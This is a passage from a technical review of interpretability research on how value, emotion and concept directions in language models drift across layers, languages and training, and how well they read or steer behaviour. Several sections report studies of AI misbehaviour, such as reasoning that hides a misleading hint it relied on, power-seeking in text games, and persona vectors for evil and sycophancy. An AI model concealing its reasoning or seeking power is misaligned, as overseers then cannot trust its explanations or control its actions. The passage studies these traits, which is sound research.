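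The paper describes the direction at the end of a region as settled, but its evidence for this is modest. The average cosine between each settled direction and the direction one layer later was 0.906. In 45% of cases, the region ended at the model's last layer, so the direction was compared with itself and the cosine was automatically 1. The average for the remaining cases was 0.828. The paper acknowledges this, and also that it did not measure whether the direction lasts until the output. If every later layer turned the direction by the same amount, with a cosine of 0.828 per layer, and the turns were independent, the cosine with the settled direction would fall to 0.15 after ten layers.

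Risk-taking is closer to what people ordinarily call a value. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used nine methods to build directions for it in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The methods drew on sources such as instructions to take risks, a model's own choices in a card game, and descriptions of people who seek thrills. For eight of the nine methods, the cosine between a method's directions two layers apart was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to chance. This is roughly what we would expect if the direction turned independently every two layers, since 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

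The exception was a direction built from replies the model wrote while playing a bold or a cautious persona. The cosine similarity between versions of this direction from layers that were 14 to 16 layers apart was still 0.4 to 0.5.

| Direction | Layers apart | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Value axis in Qwen3-8B, across layer 13 | various | near 0 |
| 17 concepts, start to end of a region | various | 0.285 |
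| 17 concepts, one step beyond a region | 1 | 0.828 |
| Risk-taking, eight methods | 2 | about 0.5 |
| Risk-taking, eight methods | 8 | near chance |
| Risk-taking, from persona replies | 14 to 16 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The persona direction's stability might come from how it was computed. The researchers averaged activations over whole replies, and the bold and cautious replies contained different words. Most of the other methods compared activations at one token, or over neutral passages that were the same for both poles. The value axis is also stable over many layers, and it too comes from averages over differing stretches of text. *Geometric Evolution Maps* used only the final token and found much more drift.

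A direction averaged over many tokens may persist across layers because averaging removes features that matter only for predicting the next word, which change a lot with depth. Alternatively, it may persist only because it partly encodes vocabulary, and the words themselves can still be detected in the residual stream. Building a direction with both methods from the same replies, then repeating this with neutral text, would help separate the two explanations. A stable direction is not necessarily a purer measure of the value.

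### Drift of the concept and drift of the stream

A low cosine between a value's directions at different layers could mean that the model handles the value differently at each depth, or that the whole residual stream is changing, and every direction with it. The best evidence on this comes from *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026), which studied mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces rather than values. The method applies equally well to values.

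Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each concept and ran them through four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, a concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all the concepts. The cosine similarity between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and it decayed over about 10 or 11 layers.

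For comparison, Gangloff made 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their vectors drifted at the same rate as those of the real concepts, so the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of the concepts. A cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring layers is therefore not evidence that a model has a stable representation of a value, because vectors made from random texts can score as high.

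If the stream changes as a whole, one map should describe the change for every concept. Gangloff used 75% of the concepts to fit a single map between two layers, constrained to act as a rotation on the space spanned by the concept vectors. The table shows how close the map's predictions came to the actual vectors for the remaining 25%, compared with assuming that the vectors were the same in both layers.

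| Layers compared | Cosine if nothing moves | Cosine with the shared map |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four apart | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The shared map accounts for 62% to 83% of the squared length of a new concept's vector four layers later, compared with 34% to 62% if the vector is assumed not to move. Much of the drift is therefore common to all the concepts. Some of the rest is presumably specific to each concept, and some is error in the fitted map.

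The relations between concepts were even more stable. Gangloff computed the similarities between all pairs of concepts at one layer and compared them with those at another, finding a relational similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. The individual directions fell into three blocks of layers, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth in all four models. The value axis turns sharply at layer 13, about a third of the way through Qwen3-8B, so the turn could be a boundary of this kind. If so, it would not be specific to expected success. A pseudo-concept made from random parts of the same conversations could test this.

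Gangloff acknowledges that both results are somewhat too favourable because the same texts supplied the vectors at every layer. If the 90 texts about groups happen to mention symmetry unusually often, the vector for groups shifts at every layer, and the relations look more stable than they are. The effect could be considerable, because vectors from separate halves of a concept's texts have a reliability of only about 0.70 at a single layer. Adjacent layers could hardly agree at 0.88 to 0.90 unless their vectors shared much of their error. Using one half of the texts at one layer and the other half at the next would remove this bias.

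### How stable are the relations among values?

Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar comparison for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors at each of 14 evenly spaced layers through the central part of the model, then compared the resulting tables of cosines between layers. The tables were highly similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, so this comparison is much more demanding than one based on a handful of moral concerns.

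The principal components were less consistent. At some layers arousal was mostly the second component, while at others it was a mixture of the second and third. Components are ordered by variance, so a small change in variance can reorder them even when the space of emotions keeps its shape. Anyone who tracks "the second component" through a model may therefore be tracking different things at different layers.

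Kocielnik and colleagues also found that the relations between directions changed less from layer to layer than the directions themselves. At every depth they examined and in all four models, risk-taking directions built in similar ways resembled each other, while those built from very different material were almost perpendicular. The kind of material behind each pair of directions accounted for 60% of the variation in their cosines, and depth for 4.5%. Because every direction rotates across layers, they compared pairs within each layer and then averaged the cosines over layers. Averaging each direction over layers first would have changed the figures by a factor of about eight.

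But the cosines between similar directions did change with depth. They rose between about a quarter of the way and halfway through the models, then levelled off. A rotation would have kept them constant, so the earlier layers must do more than rotate the directions. Relational similarity can miss such changes because it compares the pattern of the cosines, not their sizes. If all the cosines among a set of values halved, their correlation with the original cosines would still be 1, even though the values had become much more distinct.

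The evidence on moral values is mixed. The mean cosine among Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions barely changed from layer 6 onwards, but individual pairs can change while the mean stays constant, and the six directions did cluster differently at different layers. *Value Entanglement* gives clearer evidence of change, since the correlation between moral and economic scores changed sign with depth. A rotation of the whole stream leaves every score unchanged, so it could not have caused this reversal. At different depths, either the model relates the two kinds of value differently or the directions measure different things.

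### Fixed components and changing mixtures

Another way to look for persistence is to describe every layer with the same dictionary of directions. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all of a model's layers, mainly using small Pythia models. Each component in its dictionary has the same direction at every layer. Because the residual stream preserves information by default, they expected a component that became active at one layer for a given token to stay active at later layers.

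Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a component of the dictionary was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance of the layers at which a component was active was about 100 times larger across many tokens than for a single token. So the dictionary's directions are usable at several layers, but a signal along one of them often doesn't persist from one layer to the next.

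This might happen because a later layer cancels the signal, or because the signal changes direction until another component describes it better. The signal might also be left out in favor of stronger ones, since the researchers' standard setting allowed only 32 components to be active at once. To test whether a change of format was responsible, Lawson and colleagues first converted each layer's activations towards the format of the final layer, using a linear map that other researchers had fitted for that layer. This did not clearly make components active at more layers. The test is incomplete, because those maps were designed to predict the model's output and may not align features that the output does not yet depend on. Components stayed active over more layers in larger models, so results from the small models may understate how much persists in current ones.

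Tracing a signal by the cosine between components can also miss a direct causal link, because a layer can read along one direction and write its result along a perpendicular one. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) treats cosines as a baseline and measures the change that a feed-forward block causes:

Δz = E(r) − E(r − m)

Here r is the residual stream after the layer, m is what the feed-forward block added, and E converts activations into the strengths of the dictionary's components. The difference shows which components the block strengthened or weakened, regardless of their angle to the previous layer's components. A similar measurement could show whether a value's direction at layer 20 depends on its direction at layer 10.

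Individual neurons in a feed-forward block offer fixed reference points. A neuron's output weights don't change after training, so each time it fires, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so they are reasonable units for tracing what a model writes to the stream.

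*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) studies individual coordinates of the residual stream. It suggests that a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons may respond to the same things those neurons do, but leaves testing this explanation to future work.

A value direction could change from layer to layer even if every coordinate kept its meaning. Suppose that three coordinates of a toy model always stand for pleasant wording, agreement and an intention to help. Approved requests might differ from disapproved ones by (0.8, 0.6, 0) at an early layer and by (0, 0.6, 0.8) at a late layer. The cosine between these two directions is 0.36, because a difference in intention to help has replaced the difference in wording.

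### What a direction tracks at each depth

Something like this happens with the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude pairs of prompts that were identical except for one word or number, and compared the emotion scores at each layer. In one pair, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party. At the word that changed, the scores for "happy" differed most in the early layers. Over the party description, which was the same in both prompts, the scores barely differed in the early layers but still differed in the late ones. That difference was especially large just before Claude's reply.

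Three other comparisons followed the same pattern:

- In the Tylenol example, the early layers showed no clear difference between the safe and the dangerous dose. The score for "terrified" diverged only in later layers, once the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.
- When a user said that they were *not* feeling an emotion, the early layers scored the emotion word almost as if the "not" were missing. By the late layers the score had dropped to nearly zero.
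- When a message described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them with a word like "her", that person's emotion scored low in the early layers and rose in the later ones.

The vector for "happy" therefore measures something closer to the word in early layers and something closer to the situation, or the emotion suited to the coming text, in later ones. This limits what the stable relations among the emotions can show, because Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories in which the wording usually matches the situation. Sad and grieving stories, for example, resemble each other in both vocabulary and circumstances, so the relations would look much the same whichever of the two a layer represented. The researchers themselves expected a simple text encoder to find a similar structure.

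Good evidence for a persistent value signal would include cases where wording and meaning conflict. For example, researchers could use a moral direction to score a polite request for help with fraud and an angry request for help with homework at every layer. If the two requests swapped ranks between layers, the direction would not be measuring the same thing throughout, even if the relations among the moral directions stayed fixed.

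### The best layers for reading and steering

In Gemma-3-27B, the preference vector from layer 32 predicted utilities best, but the one from layer 23 steered choices best. The best layers can differ because prediction and steering depend on different properties of the model. A direction predicts preferences well at layers where the activations for preferred and dispreferred tasks are far apart relative to their spread. How well it steers depends on how strongly later layers respond to changes along it, and that response may not peak at the same layer.

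The choice of tokens may also matter. The researchers read preferences near the end of a prompt containing one task, but steered at the task tokens in a prompt offering a choice between two. A change at a task's tokens can only affect the answer if attention in later layers carries it forward. If attention has already moved most of the information about each task to later tokens by layer 32, steering at the task tokens there would come too late, even though that information is easiest to read at the end of the prompt around that depth. Steering at the end of the prompt at both layers would test this.

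Gangloff found the same kind of mismatch within one setup. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the concept vectors separated texts about their own concept from others with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77 at each tested layer from 4 to 24. Steering was strongest at layers 8 to 16 and about half as strong at layers 4 and 24, although layer 24 was one of the best for separating texts. The steering effect was small at every layer and hardly changed what the text was about, so these figures are better evidence of where steering works than of how well it works.

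The reading curve was so flat that its peak had little meaning. When Gangloff recomputed it for the 32-billion-parameter model on 30 random halves of the texts, the best layer was 24 in 10 of them and 60 in the other 20. *Geometric Evolution Maps* also found that the exact layer mattered little. Directions from just beyond the region where a concept forms beat directions from the peak of separation in 69% of cases, but they beat a control matched for depth in only 53%, no better than chance, so the benefit came from using later layers in general. If Gemma's reading curve is also flat, its best reading layer is partly an accident of the data, and the more important finding is that steering there works only over a narrower range.

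Reading and steering directions can also differ at the same layer. For each concept, Gangloff computed the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name, then tested whether the concept vector was closer to that direction than to the directions for 11 other concepts of the same kind. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.08.

| Layer of the 64-layer model | Emotions | Mathematical concepts with everyday names | Other mathematical concepts |
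|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The two kinds of direction match much better near the output, where the stream determines the next word. Even for emotions, the average cosine between the two at layer 36 was only 0.09, so the concept vector would need to be about 11 times as long as the other direction to promote the emotion's name equally. A direction that works well for reading a value in the middle of a model may therefore steer mostly through its small overlap with directions that later layers use. Anthropic's interpretability team similarly reported in May 2026 that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

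Researchers can steer at several layers instead of choosing one, computing a separate direction for each. Kocielnik and colleagues steered at a band of 8 or 9 alternate layers in the middle of each model. When they narrowed the band to about three-quarters of those layers, 85% of the effect remained, and when they narrowed it to about half, 61% remained. So the effect builds up over many layers and does not depend on finding a single best one. This is persistence in a practical sense, because risk-taking directions eight layers apart contribute to the same change in the model's answers even though they have almost nothing in common geometrically.

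## Does a value direction hold when the prompt, the language or the training changes?

Two directions for the same value, found under different prompts or at different stages of training, usually overlap only in part. They often steer behaviour in much the same way even when they hardly overlap. As described earlier, a preference vector from Gemma's default assistant steered other personas better than it predicted their preferences, and misalignment directions depended on whether the training data was chat or code.

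### The same value with and without an instruction

A model may express a value when someone tells it to or without being told. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* calls the first kind of expression prompted and the second intrinsic, and compares them for Schwartz's ten values, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations that related to the values. The models answered them with an empty system prompt and with one that set a value, such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers expressed the value. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and used these averages to compute two difference-in-means vectors for each value at each layer. The intrinsic vector came from the answers given with the empty system prompt, and the prompted vector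 came from the answers given with the value instruction.

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value had a positive cosine at every layer, so they have something in common. But the two conditions also introduce different confounds. Without an instruction, the user's question largely determines whether an answer expresses the value, so an intrinsic vector may partly track topic. In the paper's example for achievement, advice on getting a higher salary expresses the value, and advice on separating self-worth from productivity does not. With an instruction, the answers that express the value are also the ones that follow the instruction, so a prompted vector may partly track instruction-following.

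This account fits the words that each vector makes more likely. After the researchers removed the overlap with the prompted vector, the intrinsic vector for tradition made "famous", "tourist" and "picturesque" more likely, and the one for power did the same for "business", "industry" and "market". These words relate to subjects in which the values tend to come up rather than to the values themselves.

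### Splitting two vectors into shared and unique parts

To separate what the vectors have in common from what distinguishes them, the researchers used a singular value decomposition. It finds the axis along which the two vectors have the greatest combined squared length, which they call the shared axis, and a perpendicular axis that captures the difference. For two vectors a and b of length 1 with a positive cosine c, the axes are

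shared = (a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

difference = (a − b) / √(2 − 2c)

Suppose the intrinsic and prompted vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity c of 0.6. The shared axis then accounts for (1 + c)/2 = 80% of their combined squared length, and the difference axis accounts for the other 20%.

For steering, the researchers instead isolated each vector's unique part by subtracting its projection onto the other vector. The intrinsic remainder is a − 0.6b, which has length 0.8. The table gives the cosine of each vector with the two axes.

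| Vector | Shared axis | Difference axis |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, a | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Prompted, b | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Intrinsic remainder, a − 0.6b | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Prompted remainder, b − 0.6a | 0.45 | −0.89 |

Each remainder is perpendicular to the other vector but still has a cosine of 0.45 with the axis the two vectors share. Steering with a remainder therefore does not test only what is unique to one vector.

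The name "shared axis" can also mislead, because even two almost perpendicular vectors have one, and it accounts for about half of their total squared length. If the vectors differ in length, the axis tilts towards the longer one. For example, if c = 0.6 and the prompted vector is twice as long as the intrinsic one, the shared axis has a cosine of 0.99 with the prompted vector but only 0.70 with the intrinsic one.

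The shared axes still seem to capture something about values. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, the first two principal components of the ten shared axes explained 72.5% of their variance, compared with about 22% expected for ten unrelated centred vectors. The values also fell into groups that match Schwartz's circle. The difference axes showed no such pattern. The shared-axis result is the best evidence so far that a list of values might lie close to a plane, although related values may have similar axes partly because the same answers often express both.

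The researchers similarly sorted individual neurons by whether their output lay within 30° of the shared axis or of either end of the difference axis. Neurons with random outputs would fall into these three groups equally often, but the shared group was the largest at every threshold tested. Amplifying the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised value scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for neurons unique to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those unique to the intrinsic vector. The shared neurons may have had a larger effect partly because more of them were amplified.

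### From English to other languages

The researchers built the vectors from English answers and tested them on Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people and asks respondents to rate how similar they are to each on a six-point scale. The table shows how much steering raised Llama's score for the target value, averaged over the ten values.

| Steering vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
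|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.22 | +1.20 | +1.14 | +1.52 | +0.44 |
| Prompted | +1.73 | +1.36 | +1.35 | +2.12 | +0.43 |
| Intrinsic remainder | +0.26 | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.10 | +1.12 | +1.30 | +1.34 | +0.41 |

The intrinsic and prompted vectors both work about as well in Chinese, Spanish and French as in English, and less well in Korean. They therefore can't consist mainly of English vocabulary. When their overlap is removed, the intrinsic vector loses most of its effect, while the prompted vector keeps most of its effect. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers added each vector at its original length, and a longer vector has a stronger effect.

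Transfer between languages failed in the smallest model. Intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them by 0.18 in Chinese and 1.61 in Korean. Both remainders also lowered the Korean scores by about 1.4. Since four different vectors lowered the Korean scores by similar amounts, the most likely explanation is that adding any vector disrupts this model's answers in Korean. The result is therefore weak evidence about where the model represents values in Korean.

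The researchers also steered the models on 2,973 everyday dilemmas and had a judge model compare the answers with unsteered ones. In one dilemma, a team leader with a deadline has to decide whether to ask a struggling employee to work overtime. The unsteered model already suggested flexible hours and a later deadline, which left little room to add benevolence. On the questionnaire, values that scored higher before steering gained less, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. A value may therefore be hard to raise because its score was already high, not because its direction is poor.

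Both kinds of vector also had the expected effect in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that records unethical behaviour. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking by 6.6% with the intrinsic vector and 11.3% with the prompted one. Steering towards benevolence reduced it by about 3% with either vector.

### Obedience and varied wording

If prompted vectors contain obedience, subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one should leave a similar vector for every value. The ten differences were similar, with an average cosine of 0.476 with each other, and their mean accounted for 48% to 68% of their variance.

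They then steered along this mean difference while the model answered the questionnaire. When the system prompt told the model to hold a value, steering raised the score for that value. When the prompt told it not to hold the value, the same steering lowered the score. A direction for values in general would have raised the score both times. Steering also made the model follow instructions more closely on tasks unrelated to values, such as translation.

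The researchers compared their value vectors with an altruism vector that earlier work had built from contrasting system prompts. One would not expect power to resemble altruism, and the intrinsic power vector had a cosine of only 0.03 with the altruism vector, while the prompted power vector had a cosine of 0.23. Two vectors can therefore resemble each other because researchers built both from prompts, and a rising score along a prompted vector could mean that the model is following its instructions more closely.

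The intrinsic remainder, the part unique to the intrinsic vectors, seems to make wording more varied. One measure of variety is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. In English, steering Qwen2.5-7B with the intrinsic remainder gave a share of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the prompted remainder. The gap was far smaller in Llama (0.395 versus 0.369) and almost absent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so this effect is less well established than the one on compliance.

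Vectors averaged over all the tokens in each answer also steered better than vectors built from only the first, middle or last five. In Llama, the intrinsic vector from the middle five tokens lowered the target value's score by 1.41 points, while the full average raised it by 1.42. Five tokens may give a noisier estimate, or the value's direction may change over the course of the answer.

### Different hints, different datasets

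Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied a trait close to honesty in different settings. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an unethical insider tip. They then looked for a direction separating written reasoning that mentions the hint from reasoning that doesn't.

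For each of four hints, they built vectors in several ways. Two methods take a difference in means, using either the model's own reasoning or responses written from a template. Two others search for a vector that makes the model likely to produce a chosen text, such as a sentence acknowledging the hint. The table shows the cosines between these vectors for two of the three models.

| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B |
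|---|---|---|
| Different hints, model's own reasoning, each at its own layer | −0.84 to 0.23 | −0.20 to 0.82 |
| Different hints, template responses, one common layer | 0.81 to 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Professor hint, same layer: own reasoning and template | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Professor hint, same layer: difference in means and search | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

One could describe the direction for mentioning a hint as nearly constant, reversed or completely different, depending on the row. The high cosines in the second row may partly reflect the templates, since similar sentences for every hint would give similar vectors. The first row reflects differences between layers as well as between hints, because the researchers chose a separate layer for each vector.

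The most extreme values in that row look suspicious. The 0.82 comes from comparing vectors from layers 15 and 41, and most of the directions in the previous section would have changed almost completely over that many layers. A single very large coordinate could explain both the 0.82 and the −0.84, since it would push the value up if it had the same sign in both vectors and down if it had opposite signs. Rescaling the coordinates before comparing the vectors would show whether this happened.

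Only Gemma-3 12B responded reliably to steering, most of all on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. There the vectors from all four methods raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the professor by 24 to 28 percentage points, even though some were perpendicular to each other. A vector built on a different set of questions also worked on MMLU, though its cosine similarity with the vector built on MMLU was only 0.04.

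When a vector built on one dataset was applied to a second, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built on the second dataset, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the first. Across hints, the corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The 0.97 and 0.87 are inflated because both measurements used the same questions and so shared the same random errors. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.75 across datasets and 0.41 across hints, but smaller samples account for much of that fall.

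The effect of steering therefore depends far more on the setting where the vector is applied than on the setting where it was found. The perpendicular vectors might all influence the same later step in the model. Or adding almost any vector of this length might make Gemma-3 12B mention hints more often on MMLU, which could be tested by steering with random vectors of the same length. As evidence against this second explanation, steering added a mention in 29% of the MMLU answers and removed one in only 3%, whereas a vector that merely changed the answers at random should do both. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, steering added a mention in 22% of answers and removed one in 16%, so most of the changes cancelled out.

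### Agreement among the examples

Braun and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their seven types of prompt gave different vectors with similar effects. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looks for ways to predict from the activations how reliably a vector will steer the model. The thesis uses Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

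Each question gives one activation difference δ_i, the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement measures how closely the individual differences follow that average:

A = average over i of cos(δ_i, v)

If every δ_i has length 1, A is simply the length of v. With n examples and an average cosine of ρ between pairs of different examples,

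A² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

For 100 examples, A is about 0.71 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.51 when ρ = 0.25. Even when the examples have nothing in common (ρ = 0), A is 0.10 for 100 examples and 0.32 for 10, so comparing behaviours by A requires the same number of examples for each.

Higher agreement predicted more reliable steering, and so did a wider gap between the two classes of activations along v, relative to their spread. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

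That is plausible, but agreement can also be low for a behaviour with exactly one direction. Suppose every δ_i is the same signal of length 1 plus perpendicular noise of length 3 that reflects the subject of the question. Each δ_i then has a cosine of only about 0.32 with the signal. Averaging 1,000 independent examples cancels most of the noise, so v has a cosine above 0.99 with the signal. To tell the two cases apart, one could measure how far each δ_i extends along v. They should all extend about equally far if there is one direction, but if there are several, some will extend much further than others and some may point backwards.

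### Before and after training

*The Assistant Axis* found nearly the same persona components in Gemma 2 27B before and after assistant training, so the main dimensions along which characters differ were already present before that training. Other findings suggest that assistant training changes more. It roughly halved the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's value vectors and Schwartz's circle, and it made preferences in Gemma-3-27B easier to read on new topics.

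Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They looked for four traits in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A model at this stage can't follow a system prompt, so they wrote a description of a character called Alex, who has the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue the text. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The trait's persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two remaining sets.

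Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can only find them once the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

These early vectors also steered the finished assistant, although vectors from later in pretraining had a stronger effect. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which is enough for steering but far from the same direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through all later training, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

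Some of the gap may be estimation error, because early models produce fewer usable continuations. The whole residual stream may also drift as training changes the weights, just as it does from layer to layer. Gangloff used pseudo-concepts made from random texts to measure drift between layers, and they could also show how much of the change here is specific to the traits. Most of the movement happened early, and successive versions stayed close to each other throughout.

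Assistant training changed how strongly the vectors worked. The first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, weakened only the vector for impoliteness. The vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened in the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference. A weaker effect doesn't show that the direction has disappeared, since later layers may respond to it less.

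Every method Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to elicit a trait gave a vector that worked, but different methods brought out different sides of the same trait. The general pattern was the same in a second model, Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data.

### When the behaviour itself is unstable

A direction can't predict a value reliably if the model's behaviour doesn't express that value consistently. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues studied how different prompting strategies affect the way models rank values, and concluded that the rankings are not stable. If a direction built under one prompt fails under another, the reason may be that the model's priorities changed with the prompt.

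The same vector can give different results depending on how researchers measure the value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, the models also answered the questionnaire freely, and GPT-4o rated their answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the effect of the prompted vectors on Llama at twice the steering strength used above.

| Language | Six-point questionnaire | Free answers, rated 0 to 10 |
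|---|---|---|
| English | +1.02 | +0.88 |
| Chinese | −1.71 | +0.52 |
| Spanish | +1.33 | +1.23 |
| French | +1.81 | +1.27 |
| Korean | −1.10 | +0.73 |

In Chinese and Korean, steering with the vectors lowered Llama's questionnaire scores for the target values but made its free answers express those values more. Whether the directions appear to transfer to these languages therefore depends on the measure. Strong steering may have interfered with Llama's ability to use the questionnaire's six-point scale in these languages.

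Disagreement between measures also limits how well any direction can predict all of them. If the value scores from two formats correlate at 0.3, a direction that predicts one set perfectly will correlate at only 0.3 with the other. Researchers therefore need to know how well behaviour in the old setting predicts behaviour in the new one before they attribute a failure in the new setting to the direction.

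## What can a reading of these directions tell us about a model's values?

Suppose a probe for honesty gives a high score while a model writes a reply. One could conclude that the activations contain information about honesty, that the model is using this information, or that the model is generally honest, but each conclusion needs different evidence.

| Inference | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The probe beats simple baselines on new examples, including ones where honesty and its usual correlates come apart |
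| The model uses it | Changing the signal changes the behaviour in question, and equally large random changes do not |
| It reflects a lasting disposition | The score predicts what the model does in other tasks and under other prompts |

A model can contain information that never affects its behavior. It can also use a signal only while it is prompted to play a role, such as a miser or a thief, so showing that the model uses a signal doesn't establish that it has a lasting disposition.

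### How 95% became 61%

Small mistakes in a test can invalidate even the first inference. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested whether a model's activations show which of two replies a person preferred. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same stack of layers four times for every token. The pairs of replies came from a public Anthropic collection of conversations, so the labels record people's preferences, not the model's.

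The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 95.2% for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The corrected version of November 2026 reports 64.7% and 61.5%. Choosing the longer reply works about 52% of the time, so the information is present but weak.

The network's original score was too high because the test always put the preferred reply first. The network's output was the sum of a part that depended on the content and a constant bonus for the first reply, which averaged 1.26. If the content favoured the second reply by 0.5, the output still favoured the first by 0.76, which counted as correct. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting the results cancels the bonus.

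Information from the linear probe's test set leaked into its training set. Each pair of replies supplied two examples, the difference Δ between their activations and its negative, and the random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Since w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), a probe that had memorised the training example would also get the test example right. Splitting the data by pair prevents this leak.

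The first version had also concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a probe on differences did far better than a probe on single replies. But if a and b are the activations for two replies, then

w · (a − b) = w · a − w · b

A linear probe on differences in effect scores each reply separately and subtracts, whether or not the model does anything similar. For example, if the probe's weights are w = (2, 1) and the two replies' vectors are a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2), the replies score 7 and 4, and their difference, (2, −1), scores 3. Because each reply has a single score, the probe cannot represent a cycle in which each of three replies beats the next. After the corrections, the probe trained on single replies ranks pairs with 60.8% accuracy, almost as well as the one trained on differences.

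A nonlinear network can represent a real comparison of two replies. Kirin trained one network that reads both replies together, which reached 65.6%, and another that scores each reply separately, which reached 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it is unclear whether the comparison adds anything. Gemma's preference vector has the same limitation as Kirin's linear probes, because it gives each task one score regardless of how the model compares tasks.

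### Moral information that refusal hardly uses

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3-7B gives an example of information that is present in the model but has little effect on one behaviour. The swapping experiment described earlier used 42 pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgments, and it measured the effect on both refusal and judgment. Each effect is a shift in the score along a direction, just before the model's reply. The table gives the share of a full swap's effect that remained when the swap covered only the top components of the moral subspace.

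| Moral components swapped | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding moral components beyond the third to the swap keeps increasing the effect on judgment but not on refusal. Swapping just one direction for harm produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, so harm seems to be the main moral information that refusal draws on. Because a component can affect judgment without affecting refusal, saying that the model uses it is incomplete without saying which behaviour depends on it.

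The training history may explain the gap. OLMo-3's moral subspace had nearly reached its final pretraining form before any assistant training, and later training rotated it once, by about 40°. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the model before assistant training, so most of it was new.

But the evidence for the gap is limited. The confidence interval for one measure of the difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The 16 components also miss a third of what affects judgment, so some of what affects refusal could be moral information outside them.

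The result does not hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral subspace produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal in that model draws broadly on moral information. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion. How well a score along a moral direction predicts refusal may therefore vary widely between models.

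### What a model reports about risk and what it does

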